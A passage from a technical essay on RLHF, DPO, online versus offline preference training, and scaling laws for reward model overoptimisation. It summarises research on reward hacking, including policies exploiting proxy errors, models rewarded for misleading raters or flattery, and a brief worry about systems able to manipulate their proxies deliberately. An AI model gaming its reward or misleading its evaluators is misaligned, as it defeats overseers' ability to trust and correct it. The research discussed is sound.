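where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

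r(x, y) = β · ln(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x)

Substitute this for r in the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when π = π\*.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question: a vague one (A), a correct one (B), and one that is correct and clear (C). With β = 1, the formula multiplies their starting probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e², giving 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. Their sum, Z, is 2.154, and dividing each by Z gives the fourth column below.

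| | Reward | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Probability of B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Probability of C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

At β = 1, the best policy has an objective of 1.06 − 0.30, or about 0.77. A policy that always gave C would earn a reward of 2, but its divergence would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so its objective would be −0.30, which is worse than the untrained model's 0.50.

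The formula also limits what the model can discover, because an answer the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. At β = 1, an answer with a starting probability of one in a million would need a reward about 13 points above A's to become as likely as A. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes such training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution.

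Unlike this toy model, a real one has too many possible answers to compute the sum Z. The early RLHF systems therefore approximated the solution by trial and error, using an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It draws answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model a little at a time.

### How Direct Preference Optimization avoids reinforcement learning

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that avoids both Z and the trials. It uses the equation for r above, which implies that every policy is the best one for some reward. One can calculate that reward from the policy's probabilities, apart from the unknown term β · ln Z(x).

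The unknown term does no harm, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · ln Z(x), and subtraction removes it. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) and

d = β · ln(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − β · ln(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))

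The table confirms this for β = 1, where training has multiplied the probability of C by 3.43 and that of B by 1.26. The logarithms of these factors are 1.23 and 0.23, so d is 1.00, the difference between the two rewards. The policy therefore predicts that a person will prefer C to B 73 percent of the time, as a separate reward model with those rewards would.

In DPO, the rewards are unknown, but the training data contains pairs of answers with a person's choice in each. The loss for a pair is −ln σ(d), where y₁ is the chosen answer. Before training, π equals π₀, so d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Ordinary supervised learning then makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and it changes the model most on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting. DPO needs no separate reward model,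 and the language model generates no text during training.

The experiments comparing DPO with PPO used models of up to 6 billion parameters. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58 percent of the time. The dialogue test was weaker because the only available PPO model did no better than an untrained one, so DPO was compared with a different method instead.

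DPO took a few months to be adopted. It appeared in May 2023, when many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, people needed until about that autumn to find the right data and settings. Open models trained with DPO followed, such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters.

### Two ways of denying that RLHF is reinforcement learning

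In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, published *RLHF is just barely RL*. He asked readers to imagine training AlphaGo by RLHF. People would look at pairs of Go positions and say which they liked better, a reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check" from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. Karpathy expected this to fail because people's impressions of a position can mislead and, much worse, because AlphaGo would soon find positions that the reward model overrated by accident. He wrote that language models also find responses that the reward model overrates, and may start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

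All of this concerns the quality of the reward, which doesn't determine whether the training is reinforcement learning. The boat in CoastRunners also had a bad reward, and its training was reinforcement learning by any definition. Karpathy's complaint is better read as saying that RLHF lacks what made reinforcement learning powerful in Go, a reward that stays accurate however hard the program optimizes for it. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* reports that Karpathy saw RLHF as a stopgap. He still thought it useful on balance, since most people can pick the best of several poems about paperclips more easily than they can write a good one.

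He also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. Verifiable rewards have since changed this for mathematics and code, but some of his other examples, such as telling a joke, still have no programmed check.

In *RLHF without RL*, a 2024 post for the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Panchenko makes a different argument, based on where new information comes from. The thermostat learns about heating from the room, whereas in RLHF the model writes the answers itself and they are scored by a reward model that has finished learning from people. The only new information is people's choices, which the reward model learned from by supervised learning. Panchenko concludes that RLHF is at best one-step reinforcement learning and that DPO's success should not be surprising.

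This is right about systems that collect all their comparisons first. It doesn't fit the 2017 system or Ziegler's work on summaries, in which people kept making judgements that added new information.

### Online and offline training

If Panchenko is right that sampling from the model adds no information, then offline training, on a fixed set of answers, should work as well as online training, on answers generated by the current policy. Experiments mostly contradict this.

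Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss for online and offline training, so that only the source of the answers differed. They judged the results with another preference model instead of people. On four public preference datasets, online training generally gave better results for the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best result was higher on every dataset. The comparison somewhat favoured offline training, since the researchers tried many settings for it and only one fixed set for online training. Offline training produced policies that were better at telling which of two answers was preferred but worse at writing good answers.

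The researchers note that the usual benefit of learning by doing doesn't explain this advantage. An agent in a game gets the true score for each new attempt, but the online learner here was scored by a reward model trained only on the same existing comparisons, so the source of the advantage still needs explaining.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that Panchenko is right under ideal conditions. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, both methods produce the same policy. In their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, however, an online version of DPO beat the offline version, even though both used the same starting model, human data and number of training steps. The online version drew 25 summaries for each post, ranked them with the reward model, and applied DPO to the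 best and the worst. It also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why online training helped. If it helped only by supplying more examples, more prompts should have helped further, but nearly tripling the training set made almost no difference. The hypothesis they found the least evidence against is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. On this hypothesis, training the reward model first finds a simple rule for what people like, and the policy then only has to search among the ways of writing that score well under that rule. Karpathy had said that human raters find judging easier than writing, and Swamy and colleagues make the same claim about the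 networks.

Sampling has a more obvious benefit when people or an accurate program judge the new answers. In the three-answer example, a pair drawn from the starting model compares B with C only 6 percent of the time. A pair drawn from the policy at β = 0.5 does so 35 percent of the time, and by then that comparison is the most useful for training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves, in a simplified one-step setting, that the disadvantage of drawing only from the starting model can be exponentially large.

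None of this shows that a reinforcement learning algorithm is necessary. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the effect of the algorithm from the effect of how its training answers were sampled. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and with DPO, and varied how often they updated the model that generated DPO's training answers. For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the answers during training, and GPT-4 judged the trained models on a standard test. The original model won 27 percent of its comparisons. Offline DPO raised this to 53 percent, GRPO to 75, and fully online DPO to 83. Updating the generating model only once every ten steps still gave 82 percent. On a mathematics test, offline DPO scored about 54 percent, while GRPO and every online or partly online version of DPO scored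 between 57 and 59.

Fresh answers clearly mattered much more here than the choice between GRPO and DPO. The evidence covers only one model of modest size, and programs judged the answers throughout. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online training may often do better, but defends further work on offline methods because it aims to improve on DPO itself. Online sampling also doesn't fully solve exploration. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online sampling can only improve on answers the model produces, so good answers the model rarely gives remain hard to learn.

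### What laboratories use now

DPO has not replaced reinforcement learning. Lambert, who released a new version of his book in September 2026, writes that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out" even though the alternatives are far simpler. He admits that the benefit of using reinforcement learning is hard to quantify.

The published recipes combine several methods. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs that included its own answers, and finally with a small run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's R1 was trained far more with verifiable rewards and used preference reward models in a final, mixed stage. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, begin with specialist models, each trained for one domain with a lot of reinforcement learning. A final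 model then learns from all of them on text it generates itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their full recipes for ChatGPT and Claude, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their preference training is reinforcement learning in the narrow sense.

Much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning has come with coding agents, which take a sequence of actions and get feedback from an environment, as a model trained on single answers does not. An agent that fixes a program edits files, runs the code and reads the error messages. If it deletes a file in its third step, a test may fail in its twentieth, and training has to identify which step caused the failure. Because the error messages come from a computer, they can contain information that was in neither the model nor the preference data. Panchenko had made an exception for such cases, naming tool use and robotics. Karpathy also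 came to favour interactive environments, in which a model makes decisions and gets feedback on how well they work, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM training*.

Reinforcement learning in the full sense has returned to language models mostly with handwritten rewards, and less with human feedback. The reward for a coding agent, for example, often comes from tests.

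### What remains of "standard application"

The critics' argument partly supports Habryka. A one-step problem is the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, so the word "straightforward" fits language models better than it fitted Hopper. But "just a fancy word for reinforcement learning" fits them less well than it fitted Hopper, because PPO and DPO share the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and the KL penalty, and only PPO uses reinforcement learning. Habryka's phrase therefore equates RLHF with the part that developers can replace, with some loss of quality if they also give up fresh answers.

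Habryka's argument about outer alignment hardly depends on whether the training is reinforcement learning. Either way, he could still say that learning from human approval leaves open what people should approve of. DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy, so any flaw in the preferences affects both. If raters had liked a persuasive falsehood as much as they liked C in the example, that policy would have given the falsehood in 66 percent of its answers.

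He does lose some of the support he drew from the history he cited. Yudkowsky's reward button becomes dangerous when an AI can act now to control its later rewards. In training on single answers, no answer can change the score of the next one, so this training doesn't directly reward such a plan, though it can still reward an answer for misleading its rater. Training on long tasks does reward actions for their later effects, so the warning applies there, whether the reward comes from a person or a test.

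## How much optimisation a reward can withstand

Ngo's key metric was how much optimisation a reward withstands before it produces unintended outcomes. To measure this, researchers optimise a policy harder and harder against a proxy reward, check the true reward at each stage, and look for the point where the true reward stops rising. They can describe that point by the optimisation pressure applied and the gain in true reward.

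How much optimisation a reward can withstand is not a sufficient measure of its quality. A reward that is the same for every output gives no signal for changing the policy, so it withstands any amount of optimisation but is useless. The peak also misses rare failures, which Ngo's phrase covers. The true reward in these experiments is an average over many prompts, so it can keep rising while one reply in ten thousand becomes disastrous.

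### A large model in place of people

Checking the true reward at every stage with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its score as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the better. The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels.

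They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without the usual KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't train the language model, but it changes which answers come out, so it also has a KL divergence from the original model.

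That divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the model's answers that the proxy scores below the chosen one. For a single random answer, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which the selection multiplies the answer's original probability. The average logarithm of this factor is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

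or about 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of a hundred, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest. The proxy gave the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge answer 0.23, but the gold model gave them −0.34 and 0.48. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this as the number of sampled answers grows. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls.

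### Where the peaks lie

Gao and colleagues describe the average curves with two formulas. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change and its root therefore behaves more like a distance. The gain in gold score is

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α represents the benefit of optimising, and β the growing harm from the proxy's errors. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where it gives an infinite slope.

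Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). With α set to 1 for illustration, two values of β give these results:

| Best-of-n, α = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 5 |
| KL divergence at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 25 |
| Answers to draw per prompt | about 1,400 | about 2 × 10¹¹ |
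| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is back to zero (nats) | 25 | 100 |

Halving β doubles the gain, but reaching the new peak takes about 200 billion answers to one prompt, 140 million times as many as before. Nobody will draw that many, so with a proxy this good, anyone using best-of-n would run out of computing power long before it did any harm.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats but raises the gain only to 1.79. A small error in a fitted coefficient can therefore shift the predicted peak a long way while changing the predicted gain much less, so the gain is the safer number to quote.

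Larger proxies did predictably better. For reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance at any size. These results are the paper's best support for Ngo's way of thinking, because they show that researchers can measure and increase the amount of optimisation a reward withstands. One way to increase it is to add parameters to the proxy, which isn't possible with a handwritten reward.

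### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise has a third of the variance of the true score, each extra proxy point brings on average 0.75 points of true score. The true score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but on average it keeps rising with more selection.

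Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, including many that are too long. The Pong agent trained on early comparisons failed in the same way, by reaching situations nobody had judged.

A larger policy did not find the proxy's mistakes noticeably sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its proxy deliberately. They think their formulas may break down for systems that are.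 Ngo's crux concerned systems able to automate most alignment research, which are the most likely to be capable of such manipulation.

In these experiments, the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping earlier would have done. This kept the policy away from the region where the proxy fails but did not make the proxy more reliable. The researchers add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

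Collecting new labels during training should help more. Gao and colleagues consider what happens if one divides a run into k equal stages and fits a new reward model at the start of each. They assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The gain then becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

This multiplies both the distance to the peak and the gain there by k. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, four stages would raise the best gain from 1.36 to 5.4. The researchers did not test this, and they expect it to hold only up to some number of stages. But it shows that the answer to Ngo's question depends on whether "a reward" means one frozen reward model or a procedure in which people keep judging the policy as it changes.

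### What more comparisons buy

Data collected in advance is a different matter. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a preprint from September 2026, derive a limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats from its starting point:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible responses, and p is the share of those responses that would sensibly answer a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit, so extra optimisation doesn't help without data to guide it, nor does extra data if the policy isn't allowed to change further.

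The proof treats the two limits separately. It assumes that the true rewards of the responses are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the starting policy's choices don't depend on them. Shifting the whole curve upwards raises its average with the least divergence. A shift of s standard deviations produces a divergence of s²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is why the gain in these experiments initially grows with the square root of the divergence.

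The limit from data depends on how many responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one that was not compared gives an average reward. At best, the policy can pick the highest-reward response among the 2pM. The highest of m draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, and setting m = 2pM gives the second term.

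A policy can come close to this limit. Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses completely if the labels contain no errors. When both budgets are large, choosing high-ranked responses within the KL budget comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law, because each response appears in many comparisons and the errors average out.

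More comparisons raise the gain only slowly. If p is 1 and the constants are ignored, the gain grows as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 10.3 to 12.6 and the gain by 11 percent. The KL budget worth using rises by 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means drawing ten times as many answers. Early data helps slightly more, since going from 600 to 6,000 raises the gain by 17 percent. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling ln M, so someone with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion.

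To test the law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score. They also tried reweighting the same answers by the exponential of the scaled proxy score, which approximates the ideal result of RLHF with a KL penalty.

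The gain at the peak closely followed √(ln M), which explained between 97 and 99 percent of the variation when the labels contained no errors, and about 95 to 96 percent when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse, but ln M was harder to rule out. For the smallest proxy, ln M explained 99.0 percent of the variation, compared with 99.2 percent for √(ln M), and with noisy labels ln M fitted very slightly better. The experiment shows strongly diminishing returns but only partly settles their exact form.

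The agreement with theory is also a little surprising, because the theory assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. In the experiment all the test prompts were new, so a proxy could succeed only by generalising from old answers to new ones. The parameter p represents this generalisation crudely. The true rewards did not quite follow bell curves either. The law is therefore better evidence of how these particular systems behave than of why they behave that way.

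Both results can hold because they assume different ways of choosing which responses to compare. Aouad and colleagues suppose that someone chooses the pairs without knowing which responses are good, and returns can then be logarithmic. The staged procedure compares answers that earlier training has already improved, and its returns can be much better. If both calculations are roughly right, a laboratory that wants its reward to withstand more optimisation should spend its raters' time on the policy's latest answers, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

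The theory also implies that if the proxy gives each response its expected true reward, given all the comparisons, optimising it never lowers the true reward on average, however strong the optimisation. The gain levels off once the comparisons give no more information about which responses are better. A fall after the peak happens because the proxy's scores go beyond what the comparisons support, which suggests that fitting the same judgements better could remove some of the harm.

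### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, so there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this prevents overoptimisation. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried each method with seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

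Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, much as they do with a separate reward model. With a loose constraint, most models performed best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well, but a best-of-n formula fitted them about as well, so these data don't show which is better. IPO degraded less than the other methods.

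Smaller policies overoptimised more here, and the 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost at once. That differs from Gao's result, probably because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, and a small model makes a poor one.

A case with three possible answers shows how training on comparisons alone can go wrong. Suppose one rater prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has seen the third. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two. A policy that gives each of them half the time has the lowest possible loss. So does a policy that almost always gives the third answer, even if that answer is nonsense, as long as the first two remain equally likely. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted probability to sequences outside the training data.

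### Units, stand-ins and shortcuts

Ngo's comparison needs a common unit of optimisation. KL divergence does not provide one, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different methods of optimisation. They found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to make it fall. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

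KL divergence counts every change in a policy, whether or not the change matters. If a model starts out equally likely to give any of a thousand equally good replies and settles on one, the divergence is 6.9 nats, though the replies are no better. If a model comes to always give a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand, where that answer used to have a probability of 1 in 20,000, the divergence averaged over all prompts is about 0.01 nats.

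Differences between tasks are larger still. A Go program might start by choosing at random among 200 legal moves and end up always playing the same move in a given position. Over 100 moves, it would have moved about 530 nats from its starting policy, and its true reward might still be rising. This does not show that the score in Go is 50 times as robust as a reward model that peaks at 10 nats.

The proxy's score is no better as a unit of optimisation for comparing different kinds of proxy, because points in a boat race can't be compared with points from a reward model. Training steps or computation would at least be comparable between two rewards used on the same task with the same algorithm.

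The gold model is a second weak point because it is a reward model trained on human judgements, with the same basic design as the proxies, and may share some of their mistakes. In the sponge riddle, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, above the sponge, though most people who know the riddle would prefer the sponge. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, their set-up also leaves out every failure in which raters approve of something they shouldn't, such as flattery or work that only looks right. The curves therefore measure how long a proxy agrees with its labels, which may diverge from what people want much earlier.

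Measuring a full curve for every new reward model takes a lot of computation, so developers usually check how often the model agrees with people's choices on a fixed test set. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. They made ten reward models of varying quality by reversing different shares of the training labels. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the improvement from optimising the proxy by the improvement from optimising the gold model directly. If optimising the proxy yields 1.5 points and optimising the gold model yields 2, the ratio is 0.75.

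More accurate proxies tended to have better ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies of similar accuracy could give quite different results. PPO pushes the policy towards answers that score very highly, and the most informative test pairs for PPO were those in which the chosen answer was already among the best. A test set of ordinary answers contains few such pairs. Ngo's metric therefore captures a property of a reward separate from its accuracy, and researchers have to optimise against the reward to measure it.

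### When any imperfect proxy is safe

A stricter, theoretical standard is that a proxy be unhackable, meaning that no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Such a proxy would withstand unlimited optimisation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), another version of the paper on reward gaming, gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1.

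Suppose that the proxy rewards only the attic. The robot gets more proxy reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, but the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it is unhackable, because the robot can never gain proxy reward by a change that leaves fewer rooms clean. Increasing an unhackable reward can't make things worse, but the reward need not specify everything the owner wants, so the robot may never clean the kitchen.

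Even this modest safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing earns an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the proxy now favours the worse policy. The general theorem leaves only trivial exceptions because of reversals like this.

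Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be better as aids to training than as specifications to optimise fully, which Habryka could cite. They admit that their definition of hackability is very cautious, because it counts a proxy as hackable if a bad change exists anywhere, even if no training run would find it. They leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation, which is the question Ngo's metric addresses.

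Whether a limit on KL divergence keeps optimisation safe depends on how rare the proxy's largest errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are more common. They prove that with light-tailed error, the best policy gains ever more true reward as the designer relaxes the KL penalty. With heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting model.

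Suppose a proxy's error exceeds any large number x with probability 1/x². One output in a trillion then has an error above a million. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the original policy, but its average proxy reward is at least 1,000 higher. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, only one in a trillion exceeds about 7. The same change of policy then adds about 0.007 to the average proxy reward, which hardly justifies even that small divergence.

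Kwa and colleagues adapted an optimisation method to measure the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which was good news for RLHF as practised then. They caution that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities and that future sources of reward may have them. A handwritten score with no upper limit could have them, for example, since a single bug might produce an enormous number of points. Pass-or-fail checks, such as those used in RLVR, avoid this problem because their error is never larger than 1. In this respect they are safer than an unbounded learned reward, although they can still reward wrong answers.

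### Sturdier reward models

Since Gao's paper, researchers have tried to move the peak without simply adding parameters or data. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, a vector, and calculates the score from it. The loss falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores grows. The easiest way to widen that gap is to give some vectors a very large magnitude, and the magnitudes then become erratic on unfamiliar answers.

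Their remedy is an extra penalty in training, equal to a small weight times the square of the average score in each batch of examples. The penalty pulls the scores towards zero and, by their account, discourages extreme ones. Reward models trained this way agreed better with a gold model than ordinary ones did, both on new prompts and on answers from language models that had not contributed to the training data.

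In the more relevant test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on each kind of reward model. The gold score stopped improving in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising to the end with the penalised one. This is progress by Ngo's metric, but the amount is unknown because training ended before the score with the penalised model had peaked.

Hong's team then applied the penalty to a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a high-quality synthetic preference dataset. They had no gold model to measure against, so they tested it on a benchmark of answer pairs. A relatively strong penalty raised accuracy on the hardest comparisons from 47.8 to 55.7 percent and lowered it on the easiest from 88.4 to 81.9 percent. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70 percent, so neither change was visible in the total. A policy trained on a reward model with a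 weaker penalty wrote answers about 40 percent shorter than a policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 9.0 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the other policy. The shorter answers suggest that the policy exploited a bias towards length less successfully, though quality improved only slightly.

### Learned and handwritten rewards on the same task

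All these curves compare learned rewards with one another, so they do not test Ngo's claim that learned rewards withstand more optimisation than earlier kinds. Lambert takes nearly the opposite view in *Over Optimization*, calling overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF. He argues that a learned model gives a softer signal than the rewards of traditional reinforcement learning, which designers intend to capture the task completely. CoastRunners showed that such rewards can fail to do so. Lambert's contrast holds for Go but fails for many tasks where designers had to improvise a formula, and Ngo mostly had those tasks in mind.

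Learned and handwritten rewards can fail in the same way under optimisation. Skalse and colleagues cite Atari agents trained on learned reward models and agents that Pan and colleagues trained on handwritten proxies. In both cases, the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Handwritten rewards don't always fail under the pressure that researchers apply, though, even when the researchers expect them to. Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

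*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) offers a closer comparison, between learning a reward entirely from preferences and several ways of using preferences to correct a handwritten one. The tasks come from Pan's benchmark, in which a handwritten proxy leads to bad behaviour. In traffic control, for example, a reward for the average speed of cars can teach vehicles to block the on-ramps, because cars that never join the motorway can't slow its traffic.

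Their own method keeps the handwritten reward and adds a learned correction:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre but does not exploit the reward.
3. Fit the correction to all the preferences so far, and repeat.

The method keeps the correction close to zero wherever the handwritten reward already ranks two behaviours correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour instead of raising that of the better one. This suits the usual mistake, which is to reward something too generously. The repaired rewards matched or beat those learned from scratch and needed substantially fewer preferences.

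So on these tasks, optimising the handwritten reward gave bad results, but the reward was still worth keeping because only a few of its values needed changing. This makes it harder to rank rewards by kind. The study doesn't test Ngo's ranking, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the number of preferences, not how hard they optimised each reward. A program supplied the preferences from the hidden true reward. The benchmark's tasks were also chosen to show reward hacking, which puts the handwritten proxies at a disadvantage.

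The 2017 robot experiments have the opposite bias, because they defined success by the handwritten reward. A learned reward could therefore at best hold up equally well under prolonged optimisation. The backflip had no such definition of success, but the researchers compared the flip trained on a learned reward with the one trained on a handwritten reward only once, after an ordinary amount of training.

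None of these studies optimises a handwritten and a learned reward for the same task, with the same algorithm under rising pressure, and records where each peaks on an independent measure of success. Ngo's first premise therefore rests on indirect evidence. The experiment looks feasible, since the tasks in Pan's benchmark already have a hidden true reward and training steps could serve as the unit of pressure. It would be harder to decide how much effort to allow the person who writes the reward, because two hours of work and two months may give very different peaks.

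## Tasks on which the human judge is wrong

Anyone can see that the tornado answer to the riddle about holes and water is wrong. The reward model mispredicted what people would approve of, and more comparisons could have corrected it. Habryka's objection is about a different failure, in which the reward model predicts the raters correctly but the raters are wrong. More comparisons would then only train the reward model to reproduce their mistake more accurately.

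Researchers can tell the two failures apart by showing people the outputs that the reward model scored highly. If people reject an output, the reward model mispredicted their judgment. If they approve of an output that someone with more time or knowledge can show is bad, they misjudged it.

### Not knowing and being mistaken

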